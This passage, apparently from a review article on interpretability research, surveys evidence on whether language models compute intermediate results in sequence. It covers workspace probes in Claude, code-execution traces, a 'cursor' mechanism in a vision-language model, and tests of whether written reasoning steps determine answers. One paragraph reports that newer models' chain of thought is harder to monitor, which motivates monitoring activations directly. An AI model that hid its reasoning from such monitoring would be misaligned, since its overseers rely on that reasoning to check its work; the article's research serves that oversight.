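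Nanda is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but describes the lens as a tool for finding variables, not algorithms. Nanda's group repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The multilingual experiments worked, but those on arithmetic and poetry did not. On two-hop questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris are too closely related. A model could then reach "Paris" by adding "French" to "capital city" without first identifying France. The difference in depth between the two kinds of swap counts against this explanation for Claude, but Qwen may well work that way on some questions. The failures could also come from errors in the replication or from Qwen's weaker abilities.

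Anthropic's researchers answered some of the objections with new experiments while the commentaries were still in draft. Dehaene and Naccache had asked whether concepts enter the J-space all at once, as perceptions seem to enter consciousness. The researchers mixed the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. Activations in early layers reflected the proportions, but from about 38% of the way through the model they settled close to one country or the other. In another experiment, the model did moderately worse at multi-step arithmetic while also holding a second concept. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at once, and only one or two in any single layer.

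We would expect a step-by-step process to have discrete values and limited capacity, but a shared format with no central sequence could have them too. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not found what causes a representation to enter the J-space. Until someone does, the evidence supports a common format for intermediate results and, in Claude, some calculations that use it serially, but not yet a single serial stage through which all such reasoning passes.

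### How much current models solve without writing

Ablating the J-space hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on grade-school maths problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Written steps seem to replace part of what the J-space otherwise does, so a model that writes fewer steps would have to do more of the computation internally.

Newer models can do more of this. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is "much more capable" than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning in its chain of thought, citing the model's system card, Anthropic's published account of its testing. The update also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey gives this trend as one reason Anthropic has become more interested in monitoring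 activations directly.

Improved performance without written reasoning does not show how a model solves problems. The model could be performing more steps in sequence, performing more in parallel, storing more facts in the layers where a second hop needs them, or recognizing more problems outright. The workspace study examined the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 generations, so its results on the order of steps may not apply to Mythos 5.2.

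Unwritten reasoning can also extend beyond one forward pass. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". Each copied token gave the model another pass, in which it could use activations from earlier passes. Results on problems solved without written reasoning therefore don't establish a limit on how many steps a model can perform in a single pass.

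### Order and control

Most of these experiments change a value but not the operation applied to it. When California replaces Texas, the model still looks up a capital, and when an ant replaces a spider, it still looks up a number of legs. These experiments are good causal evidence that the model computes intermediate results in order, although the two addition paths show this order only within each path. They are not evidence of control. Even in the France experiments, where the operation did vary, the words of the prompt determined whether the model looked up a capital or a currency.

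A few results come closer to identifying a control structure. Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment in which a passage implied France without naming it, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from early J-space layers left naming almost intact but made the model fail to avoid the word about five times as often. The representation's role therefore depended on the instruction. However, the researchers changed the concept rather than the instruction's internal effect, so they did not find the variable that switches between naming and avoiding.

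Nanda's group may have found signs of such a variable in Qwen. On ambiguous sentences, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean", often shortly before words such as "poem" or "song". Steering the activations away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda interprets this as the model having started a subroutine for resolving ambiguity, with the tokens representing the choice to run it. The evidence is preliminary, since removing the tokens' directions instead of steering against them had little effect, and strong steering can damage a model in other ways.

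In the clearest case, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between A and B. They gave it a history of choices that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these representations flipped the model's choice in both directions. "Switch" means B only if the last choice was A, so the model had apparently computed a rule from the outcome and then applied it to the history.

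This meets part of the test for conditional choice, because changing a computed value changed what the model did with the same data. Repeating the swap on a history that ends in B would strengthen the evidence, since "switch" should then produce A. But the procedure ends once the model has chosen, whereas in the multiplication program the test on register A also determined which steps came next. Researchers looking for that kind of branch in a forward pass would need a problem in which the chosen rule leads to several further steps, and would have to show that changing the rule changes all of them.

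## Language models asked to run code

Running code is a more direct test of control than looking up capitals or doing sums, because a program's branches determine which steps come next. Researchers also know the correct order of steps, since Python can record it as the program runs. This short function has a loop and a branch:

```
def f(n):
    x = 1
    for i in range(n):
        if x > 3:
            x = x - 2
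        else:
            x = x + 3
    return x
```

For n = 3, the variable x starts at 1 and becomes 4, then 2, then 5. The program takes the else branch, then the if branch, then the else branch again, and returns 5. A model can give this answer in a single forward pass or write out the steps first.

### Answering at once

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the answers to 24,300 short Python programs through the layers of 16 models. The programs fell into six types: passing a value along unchanged, arithmetic, choosing a branch, nested function calls, loops, and the same loops unrolled. Unrolling a loop means writing out its body once per round, so our function would contain three if-else blocks in a row. Every answer was a single digit, and the prompt ended just before it.

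The models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and came from families released between 2023 and 2025. Most of the detailed results are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which scored 50.5% on a sample from CruxEval, a benchmark in which models predict the output of short Python functions. The best models now score about 99%.

At each layer, Chen and colleagues used a linear probe to test whether the answer was *available* in the last token's activations. They also copied those activations into a prompt that kept the question but omitted the code, then ran the remaining layers. If both methods gave the correct digit, they counted the answer as *ready*, meaning the model's own later layers could use it. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an answer took an average of 10.7 of the 28 layers to go from available to ready, a phase they call *brewing*.

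The probe's early successes should be interpreted with caution. Across the models, it first read the answers to loop programs about 12% of the way through the network, probably too early for the model to have worked through several rounds of the loop. Some digits were also more common than others, so a probe could sometimes guess correctly. However, the average gap was still about ten layers when Chen and colleagues required correct readings in two or three consecutive layers.

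They sorted the programs by what happened to the answer. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and excludes the few programs where the probe never found the answer.

| Program type | Resolved: ready, and the output is right | Overprocessed: ready, but the output is wrong | Misresolved: never ready, late layers favour a wrong digit | Unresolved: never ready, no clear favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
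| Passing a value along | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Arithmetic | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |
| Choosing a branch | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Function calls | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
| Loop | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| Unrolled loop | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |

Extra arithmetic steps mainly made the model lose answers that had been ready. Deeper function calls mainly stopped answers from becoming ready at all.

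Interventions partly support these distinctions. For overprocessed programs, Chen and colleagues took activations from the layer where the answer was first ready and mixed some of them back in two layers later. This corrected an average of 47.8% of the wrong outputs, but it also spoiled 4–40% of the correct outputs in a comparison group, depending on the program type. For unresolved programs, mixing activations from the layer where the answer first became available into a layer near the end corrected 22–38% of the wrong outputs.

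Unrolling a loop saves a conventional processor work because there is no loop counter to update, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did worse on the unrolled programs. The answers became available at about the same depth as in the loop versions but were less likely to become ready. In programs that update two linked variables, Chen and colleagues traced the difference to late MLPs. Copying the outputs of the MLPs in layers 25 and 26 from the loop version into the unrolled one closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct digit's score. It corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers, so other parts of the model must also matter.

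An internal interpreter working through 4, 2 and 5 would reach the same values in both versions. The difference therefore counts against such an interpreter in this model, although the model may have had more trouble reading the unrolled text. The study tracked only the final digit, not the values in between. The branch programs also do not show that the model follows one branch. For example, one program returns 7 or 3 depending on a test, so both possible answers are already in the prompt.

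A stronger experiment on our function would be to find the activations that represent x after the first round and change them to represent 6 instead of 4. If the model uses this value to choose its branches, it should answer 2. If it follows the original path and only adjusts the arithmetic, it should answer 7.

### Writing out each line

In September 2025, Meta's FAIR CodeGen team released the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained partly to write out what Python does as it runs a program. According to *CWM* (2025), each entry in this trace lists the local variables just before a line runs, followed by the line itself. If a variable has not changed, the model writes dots in place of its value. A trace for our function would begin with the following information.

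| Entry | New values | Line about to run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n = 3 | def f(n): |
| 2 | none | x = 1 |
| 3 | x = 1 | for i in range(n): |
| 4 | i = 0 | if x > 3: |
| 5 | none | x = x + 3 |
| 6 | x = 4 | for i in range(n): |
| 7 | i = 1 | if x > 3: |
| 8 | none | x = x − 2 |
| 9 | x = 2 | for i in range(n): |

The latest line in the text marks the current place in the program, and the next line shows which branch the model took. After entry 7, the model has to find the latest value of x, in entry 6, to determine that the if branch comes next. Each update is a new entry in the text, as in Tzamos's hand-built interpreter, but the Code World Model learned its format from examples.

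A correct trace shows that the model followed a sequential procedure in the text it generated. All five features of sequential control are visible in the trace, and token generation provides the loop. But the trace doesn't show how the layers found the value of x or selected the next line, and those steps could work differently from a processor's.

The training examples came from more than 120 million Python functions, the tests of over 21,000 software repositories, and about 70,000 runs of solutions to programming contests. In an experiment with 8-billion-parameter models, adding traces to the training data raised the score on CruxEval's output questions from 44.6% to 73.9%. The full-size model scored 94.3%.

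A written trace also lets researchers find a model's first mistake. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) labels the first statement where a model's reasoning departs from what the program does. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) looks for the causes of errors in the Code World Model, which answered 85.0% of CruxEval's output questions correctly by writing traces.

Text values caused 73% of the wrong answers, although only 46% of the outputs were text. On small sets of programs that nested five functions, the model made no errors with numbers, lists and other non-text data, but scored only 25% with text. Rahmani attributes this to tokenization. The separator "-." alone is one token, but that token does not appear in the tokenized form of "a-.-.b", so the model may fail to find the separator. These errors concern how the model represents data rather than how it orders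 steps.

Rahmani tested the model on longer programs, of 8 to 128 lines, each of which rearranged the values of five variables. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, even though the model wrote down every variable after every line. It usually failed because it wrote the wrong next line. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time, so that the model only had to work out the new values, it was still 90% accurate after 128 lines.

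The model could therefore update its state reliably but had trouble keeping track of its place in the program. Only 120 rearrangements are possible, so a program of 128 lines must repeat some of them, and the text of the latest line may not show which line the model has reached. A program counter avoids this problem by storing an address. Some errors may also come from miscopying, since in Rahmani's example the model writes a line that the program does not contain and then applies it correctly.

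### Skipping steps with a neural debugger

Programmers usually use a debugger to pause a program at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, or to skip to the end of a function, rather than watch every line run. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the program's state after such commands. If we set a breakpoint at "return x" in our function, the model has to write x = 5 without first writing 4 and 2.

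They fine-tuned the Code World Model on 50 billion tokens of debugger sessions and trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on up to 150 billion tokens. The sessions came from the traces in the Code World Model's training data. The fine-tuned Code World Model predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for each of the main commands.

| Model | CruxEval score with a breakpoint at the return line | CruxEval score when skipping to the function's return |
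|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 32 billion parameters | 83.2% | 77.9% |
| Trained from random weights, 1.8 billion | 57.7% | 48.0% |

The original Code World Model scored 58.1% when predicting the output in one step, so the same model could be trained to do much more without writing the intermediate states. Accuracy still fell as the model skipped a larger share of a program's states, and it fell faster in the smaller models. These results don't show whether the model works through the skipped steps internally, but they make the question easier to study, because researchers could vary the number of skipped steps and check whether the intermediate values appear in the activations.

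The debugger models predicted lines reliably and made most of their mistakes in variable values. This is the opposite of Rahmani's result for long programs. The lines of an ordinary function usually differ from one another, which probably makes the next line easier to find.

### Changed programs and inputs

A high CruxEval score could partly come from familiarity with its questions. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr tested 14 models on altered versions of the questions in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (April 2026). They gave each program ten new inputs, rewrote its code without changing what it does, or renamed its variables. A rewrite could turn our for loop into a while loop, for example. The table gives percentages for three commercial models and the open model that did best on the original inputs.

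| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | Programs with all new inputs right | Rewritten code | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3 | 65.1 | 33.5 | 57.9 | 66.1 |

GPT-5.2 seems to have relied partly on recognizing the questions. When Spiess and colleagues added instructions about types and errors to the prompt, its score on the original inputs dropped to 76.2%, almost the same as its 76.0% on the new ones. They used each model's default settings, which may allow different amounts of reasoning before the answer. That could help explain why the smaller GPT-5 Nano did better than GPT-5.2. All three commercial models were about a year old by December 2026, so the scores do not measure the best current systems.

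The study also counted the loop and branch decisions in each run. Our function makes two per round, or six for n = 3. Across all 14 models, accuracy fell from 58.5% on runs with at most one decision to 48.1% with six or seven, and to 33.7% with 28 or more. This pattern could come from a model that works through the steps but makes occasional mistakes, or from one that recognizes only short, familiar programs. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy did not fall as decisions increased.

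Some new inputs made a program stop with an error. Passing our function the text "3" instead of the number, for example, would stop it at the for line. GPT-5.2 identified the right error only 14.8% of the time with the standard prompt, but 80.6% of the time when asked to consider errors. Its failures with the standard prompt were therefore poor evidence that it could not tell when a program would stop with an error.

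### Changed rules

Another way to test for an interpreter is to keep the program the same and change what its symbols mean. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models programs in a small version of C, along with complete formal rules for running them. One version of the rules swapped the meanings of plus and minus, "greater than" and "less than", and several other pairs.

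If we apply this swap to our function and leave the for loop unchanged, x goes from 1 to 3, then 0, then 2. The program takes the opposite branch in every round and returns 2 instead of 5. A model that ignores the rules would still answer 5. A third version replaces the operators and keywords with letters from an ancient Caucasian script, so the model can't rely on familiar meanings.

The table shows how often models predicted the final values correctly on 162 short programs written by people. Each cell gives two percentages because Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two notations, K semantics and the more detailed small-step semantics.

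| Model | Ordinary meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 99 | 97 / 98 | 94 / 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 / 100 | 79 / 79 | 94 / 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 100 | 41 / 63 | 84 / 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 / 98 | 71 / 7 | 82 / 86 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 93 / 95 | 21 / 3 | 72 / 77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with chain of thought | 75 / 77 | 3 / 2 | 56 / 48 |

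Most models did far better with unfamiliar symbols than with swapped ones, so they could use the rules to some extent. They failed mainly when a rule contradicted a meaning they had already learned. Misreading the notation probably doesn't explain the failures, since most models matched single rules to English descriptions almost perfectly in a separate test.

A wrong answer under swapped rules is evidence against a general interpreter, one that can run a program under whatever rules it receives, but the model could still have a specialized interpreter for ordinary code. A conventional processor has a fixed instruction set, and a note in its memory that redefines "add" as "subtract" would not change what its adder does. Similarly, a model could have fixed internal operations for plus and minus and still carry out a program's steps in order.

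Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the swapped rules almost perfectly on short programs. On automatically generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, its accuracy was 69% with ordinary meanings and 26% or 39% with swapped ones, depending on the notation. Writing out every step was harder still, and only four of the 11 models ever produced a complete trace with all the right rules and values. None did so for more than 35% of programs. Swapping the rules had little effect on Gemini's traces, so it probably struggled with the length and detail of the task rather than the unfamiliar rules.

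All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, September 2026) found the same reliance on familiar meanings in open-source coding models. The models had to judge whether a program was valid under the supplied rules, and they did especially poorly when those rules had changed. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, which may follow such rules better.

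Even if a model answered correctly under swapped rules, we still wouldn't know how it did so. It could consult the rule each time it meets a symbol, or translate the whole program into ordinary code first and then run that. QwQ 32B would be good for studying this, because its weights are public and it often followed the swapped rules in one notation. Researchers could let it read the swapped rules and replace only the activations at the rule for ">" with those from a prompt where the symbol has its usual meaning. If the model uses that rule to choose its branches, its answer for our function should change from 2 to −8. Researchers could also make the replacement at different points in the run to find out when the model uses the rule.

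## Keeping place across written and unwritten reasoning steps

The Code World Model could compute the new values at each line of a long program, but it lost track of which line came next. Any model that writes a long answer has a similar problem. Before each new item, it has to determine what it has already covered and what remains, and it has no register to store its place. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma et al., 2026) traces how a model does this when it lists items in an image.

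### From the question to a letter in the image

The study is mainly about Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. Its language part has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each. The test images are strips of panels, and each panel contains a shape with a letter inside it. Suppose the hearts are in panels 2, 4 and 5 of six and contain K, U and E. When asked for the letter inside each heart, the model writes "K, U, E" by the following procedure:

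1. At the word "heart" in the question, *binding heads* compare the word with the image and mark the matching panels.
2. *Relay heads* carry the location of the first match, panel 2, to the token just before the answer.
3. *Gaze heads* use this location to look at panel 2 and retrieve the K.
4. After the model writes K, largely the same binding heads match the letter to the panel it came from. At the comma that follows, the activations record that the list is complete up to panel 2. Gandikota and colleagues call this record the *cursor*.
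5. The model selects the nearest unwritten match after the cursor, panel 4, and the gaze heads read the U. The model repeats the last two steps until no matches remain, and then stops.

To test the first three steps, the researchers used questions with one answer and copied activations between runs with different images and questions. When they copied the outputs of 16 binding heads, the second run used the panel selected in the first run but output the letter from its own image in 85.9% of cases. Copying the outputs of random heads from the same layers had this effect in at most 0.1% of cases. The binding heads therefore supply a location rather than a letter, much like the pointers in lookbacks. Copying only the queries of eight heads changed which shape the model searched for, and giving eight heads the other image's keys changed where the model found it.

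The relay heads are necessary as well as sufficient. When the researchers blocked them from reading the text, the model kept its correct answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads instead. Copying the queries of the 32 gaze heads from another run changed the answer to that run's panel in 74.0% of cases. These heads return the meaning of what they attend to, and a separate group of heads determines the language of the answer.

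### A count, a set or a position

After writing the letters from panels 2 and 4, the model could record its progress as a count (two answers done), a set (panels 2 and 4 done) or a position (done up to panel 4). In an ordinary list, all three lead to the same next item. Gandikota and colleagues distinguished between them using two runs that asked about different shapes and had no letters in common. In the first run, the model had written the letters from panels 2 and 4. In the second, it had written nothing, and the matching shapes were in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. The researchers copied the activations at the first run's latest comma to the token just before the answer in the second run, one layer at a time.

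| What the copied activations record | Next answer in the second run | How often the model gave this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Count: two answers are done | Panel 3, the third match | 77.8–90.8% in layers 13–18 |
| Set: panels 2 and 4 are done | Panel 1, the first match outside the set | At most 1.2% in layers 20 and 21 |
| Position: the list is done up to panel 4 | Panel 6, the first match after panel 4 | 98.4% in layer 20, 97.6% in layer 21 |

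The comma therefore holds a count in the middle layers and a position at layer 20. In the first few layers, the copied activations only made the model skip one match, because a comma by itself implies that one letter has already appeared. A related experiment shows that the cursor does not last long, since from layer 22 the copied activations instead carried the first run's choice of next panel.

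The model takes its position from the last answer it wrote. In another experiment, after the model had written two letters, the binding heads at the second letter read an altered image that showed that letter one panel further right. The model then skipped a panel in 84.2% of cases. Moving the first letter in the same way had almost no effect. The cursor marks the panel, not the letter, since the model wrote the same letter again in 95.8% of lists where the next matching panel also contained it.

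The researchers could also set the cursor without copying it from another run. They averaged the activations at commas after each panel and found that five dimensions were enough to encode the position. Adding the direction for a chosen panel had no effect by itself, because the token before the answer lacks the activations that normally mark a comma. When they added those too, the model began its list at the first match after the chosen panel in at least 96% of images.

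### Choosing the next item and stopping

The model uses its cursor to choose the next answer, but it must also use the earlier letters to avoid repeating itself. When the researchers supplied the second letter and then the first, the model went on to the third in 87.2% of lists, although the second was the nearest match after its cursor. When the comma could not attend to the second letter, the model wrote that letter again in 52.8% of cases. When only the third letter was present, the model usually continued with the fourth but went back to the second in 34.4% of lists.

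Gandikota and colleagues located this choice in layers 20 to 25 by hiding the next panel from the text tokens, starting at different layers. The model moved on to the following match in 72.2% of cases when the panel was hidden from layer 20 onwards, but in only 2.8% when it was hidden from layer 25 onwards. The choice was therefore already complete by layer 25.

No small set of heads makes the selection. In one search, the researchers replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads in these layers. The most effective set had 64 heads, and replacing their outputs changed the next panel in only 44% of validation cases. In two other searches, switching off up to 64 heads left the next letter unchanged at least 87% of the time. The inputs to the choice and its result are easy to find and edit, but the operation that connects them is spread over many heads, so an interpretability method designed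 to find a compact branching circuit would miss it.

The model's own mistakes also occur when it selects the next panel. On longer, ten-panel strips, its most common error was to skip a match, usually while its cursor was still correct. The latest written panel could be read from the activations in 92.1% of skips, close to the 97.5% for correct answers. However, the gaze heads attended mainly to the correct next panel in only 25.4% of skips, compared with 95.6% of correct answers.

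After each letter, the model either writes a comma or ends its turn. Replacing the outputs of 64 heads at the last letter made a finished list continue in every case and an unfinished list stop in 96.8% of cases, while replacing those of random heads had almost no effect. Because these 64 heads might carry only the final decision, a better test of conditional choice changes the information the decision is based on. When the researchers copied the binding heads' outputs from a run in which matches remained, a finished list continued in 95.9% of cases. They found no equally small set of earlier heads that made an unfinished list stop.

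When the question ended with an instruction to list the letters from right to left, 16 heads in layers 18 to 23 attended to the instruction, and the model moved left from its cursor instead of right. Blocking these heads from the instruction returned the model to left-to-right order in 98.4% of lists, while with all the other heads blocked instead, the model kept the requested order in 98.4%. These 16 heads change the rule that the model applies to the same image and written letters, which comes close to selecting an operation.

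### The cursor and the program counter

Like a program counter, the cursor marks a place and affects what comes next. Experiments that overwrite the cursor provide better evidence of this than any probe could, because the model continues from the new place even though the image and question stay the same.

Unlike a processor, which stores its counter, the model recomputes its cursor from the written text at every answer, because updating a running state would soon use up its layers. The set of matching panels is not simply stored either. When the researchers changed that set at the question word, the next answer changed in only 21.0% of cases, because the model mostly recomputed the matches independently at the comma. Tzamos's hand-built interpreter also recomputes its counter, but it uses all the recorded movements, while the model's cursor depends mainly on the latest answer.

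Editing the cursor should therefore have a lasting effect only through the text. If researchers moved the cursor from panel 2 to panel 4 for a single step, the model would write the next letter after panel 4. That letter would then determine the next cursor, so the model would continue from there even though it had not stored the edit. It might return to the skipped panel once nothing remained to the right.

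The cursor also differs from a program counter because it marks a place in the data rather than among instructions, which may do quite different things. The model performs the same operation at each place in the data, so the cursor is closer to the index of a loop through a list.

Other models also have the cursor. It was equally clear in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, and in three models from other families, copying its activations made the list continue past the copied position in 86% to 94% of cases. In the smaller Qwen3-VL models, with 4 and 2 billion parameters, this happened in at most 53% and 22% of cases, and the copied activations often carried a count or the last panel itself. The mechanism also works without panels. When shapes were scattered over a blank canvas, the model read them in rows, like text, and moving the last written letter usually moved the next answer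 one place further in the model's own order. On ordinary photographs, blocking the model's attention to the object it had just named made it name that object again in 79.6% of cases.

### Finding the next step in text

A model that works only with text can use token positions to find its place. *Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) described how a two-layer transformer could do this when it writes out every step of a repeated calculation. Suppose the model is given the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and must report, for each bit, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The bits occupy positions 1 to 4, an end marker is at position 5, and the results begin at position 6. The model has written the first two results, both 1 for odd, and now needs the third bit.

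1. Attention in the first layer finds the end marker and retrieves its position, 5.
2. The first MLP subtracts 5 from the current position, 7, and adds 1, which gives 3.
3. Attention in the second layer uses this 3 to find the third bit, which is 1.
4. The second MLP combines that bit with the previous result, 1, and the model writes 0.

The attention patterns of trained models matched this design and hardly varied with the values of the bits. Cabannes and colleagues also trained a model to copy bits, then retrained only its second MLP on the odd-or-even task, and the model reached 100% accuracy. The components that keep the place are therefore separate from the one that does the calculation, as in a processor. One could test the place marker directly by changing the computed 3 to a 2 and checking whether the model fetches the second bit.

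*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) examines the other half of the procedure, the calculation of each new state. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models to write out the arrangement after every shuffle of five objects. Using activation patching, they found that the late MLPs did most of the calculation. They could assign about 90% of the neurons in the last MLP to a particular arrangement, and each of these neurons activated for various combinations of previous arrangement and next shuffle that produce its arrangement. They conclude that the model contains an implicit finite automaton.

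The neurons are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The last MLP helps produce the next token, which in this task is the new state, so we would expect any model that gives the right answer to have neurons that group inputs by their result.

In a more informative test with false states, errors in older written arrangements had almost no effect, but an error in the latest one cut the model's accuracy on the next arrangement to 1.7%. The model evidently takes its current state from the last written arrangement, although the score does not show whether it applied the next shuffle correctly to the false one. This reliance depends on training. After the researchers included false states in the training data, accuracy rose to 89.6%, and probes suggested that the model recovered the true previous state from its activations.

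These models still failed on lists longer than those in their training. After training on up to 20 shuffles, they got 99% of complete lists right at 20 shuffles, 24% at 24 and none at 30. Every step uses the same table of combinations, so the models may have had trouble finding the right shuffle rather than applying it. This would resemble the Code World Model's failures on long programs.

### Measuring progress without a written marker

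Models can also track quantities that the text never states. Gandikota and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gurnee and colleagues, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which found that a language model uses a running character count to break lines. This count affects the next token, but it measures the text's length rather than a stage in a procedure.

In long reasoning, a more useful marker would show how much of the solution is complete. To look for one, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, divided reasoning texts into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to identify which part a token came from, using only the activations at that token. The best probe, on Qwen3-4B, was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 21.2% on texts of more than 16,000 tokens.

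The labels make this result hard to interpret. Each label is the token's position divided by the final length of the text, so a probe can succeed by detecting the position and estimating how long such solutions usually are. The final length also depends partly on chance, because the same unfinished solution can continue for a few hundred tokens or several thousand, depending on which words the software samples. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The cursor experiment avoided such confounds by using examples in which a count and a position gave different answers. An equivalent test here would move the activations towards "nearly finished" and measure whether the model ends its reasoning sooner.

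### Whether the written steps determine the answer

A model might also record what kind of step it is performing. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) divided written mathematical reasoning into eight operations, including recalling a formula, making a deduction and doing arithmetic. They trained probes on the activations of three models to identify these operations. In Qwen3-8B, the probe ranked a passage of the correct type above one of another type about 94% of the time on average. A classifier given only the words did so 85% of the time, and one given only the passage's position did so 72% of the time. The same word also had different representations in different operations.

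The signal weakened at the first token of a new step when that token could not attend to the 30 tokens before it, so the signal draws on earlier reasoning. It remained strong when the step contained a factual error, so it reflects the type of operation more than whether the model performs it correctly. The labels are approximate. GPT-5 assigned them and agreed with a majority of the human annotators on 76% of the 84 passages they checked.

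A place marker would hold this kind of information, but Jeong and colleagues did not test whether it affects the next step or the answer. If it works as a marker, replacing the "recall" signal with the "arithmetic" signal at the start of a step should make the model calculate instead of looking up a formula. Without such a test, the signal could simply reflect the text the model is already writing.

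In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Wrong answers after a false step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
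| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the school mathematics problems, the model usually reached its original answer without mentioning the error. Jia and Mu attribute the differences mainly to difficulty. The same kinds of false verbal statements led to more wrong answers on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU. Altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on a BIG-Bench Hard arithmetic task, about 16 times the rate on GSM8K. The type of error also seems to matter, since false verbal statements led to wrong answers in fewer than a quarter of cases on the same arithmetic task. This may be because the model uses the numbers in its next calculation but can disregard a misleading remark.

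A model that ignores one false step may still use written steps. It can redo a short calculation correctly because it still has the question, the steps before the error and room to write new ones. It has no such shortcut for a long list of shuffles, and according to the theory of He and colleagues, a model that succeeds on that task must do its serial work while writing. The same model may therefore depend on its written steps to answer some problems but not others.

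Training also changes how a model handles errors. A version of Qwen trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 carried fewer false steps through to its answer than Gemma did. In Gemma, probes could predict whether an error would affect the answer, but moving the activations along the probes' directions usually did not change the outcome. The strongest intervention, which used eight directions, changed the outcome in only about a quarter of the cases where the error would otherwise have affected the answer.

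### Feeding hidden vectors back

Some models replace written steps with hidden vectors, which they feed back in as the next input without converting them into words. This gives the models additional serial steps but leaves no text to read. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied CODI, a method for training such models. CODI trains the same model to solve problems both with a written chain of thought and with a fixed number of vectors, and makes its activations just before the answer similar in the two modes.

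The test problems are repeated calculations. To get each new state, the previous state is multiplied by the next input, 1 is added, and the result is replaced by its remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 7 and 4, the first state is 3, the second is 3 × 7 + 1 = 22, and the third is 39, the remainder when 22 × 4 + 1 = 89 is divided by 50. A model that works step by step should compute 22 before it answers 39.

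A small three-layer model with six vectors did this on short problems, and the intermediate value was readable from all six. The researchers then changed the second input and copied in activations from the original problem. Copying them in at the marker before the first vector restored every answer, while doing so at the first vector restored about 80% and at the second about 70%. Copying them into only a later vector restored none, perhaps because the model could still read the wrong value from the earlier ones. The last input instead went straight to the answer position, where the model combined it with the intermediate value.

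| Problem | Intermediate values readable in the vectors |
|---|---|
| Two or three calculations, remainder after division by 50 | All |
| Four to 31 calculations, remainder after division by 50 | The last one or two |
| Longer problems with a prime divisor such as 41 | None |

These differences depended on the task, not on chance variation between training runs. The number of vectors doesn't explain them either, because four calculations involve only three intermediate values, which would fit in six vectors, and on the longest problems even 20 vectors did not produce a longer chain.

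Liang and Pan explain the pattern by how much information each calculation loses. With a divisor of 50, multiplying by 10 gives the same remainder for 3, 8, 13 and so on in steps of five, so ten possible states become one. About 59% of the possible inputs cause some such loss. After several losses, the early inputs hardly affect the answer, and the model can rely on the last part of the calculation. With a prime divisor, no step loses information, so the model has to keep track of the whole history, and its accuracy drops sharply. They found the same pattern in a task without arithmetic, where they could control how many operations merged different states.

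The model's partial chain is therefore a reasonable shortcut on problems that allow one. But its failures with prime divisors show that it had not learned a general procedure for updating a state, even though the architecture provided the extra steps.

### Repeating the same layers

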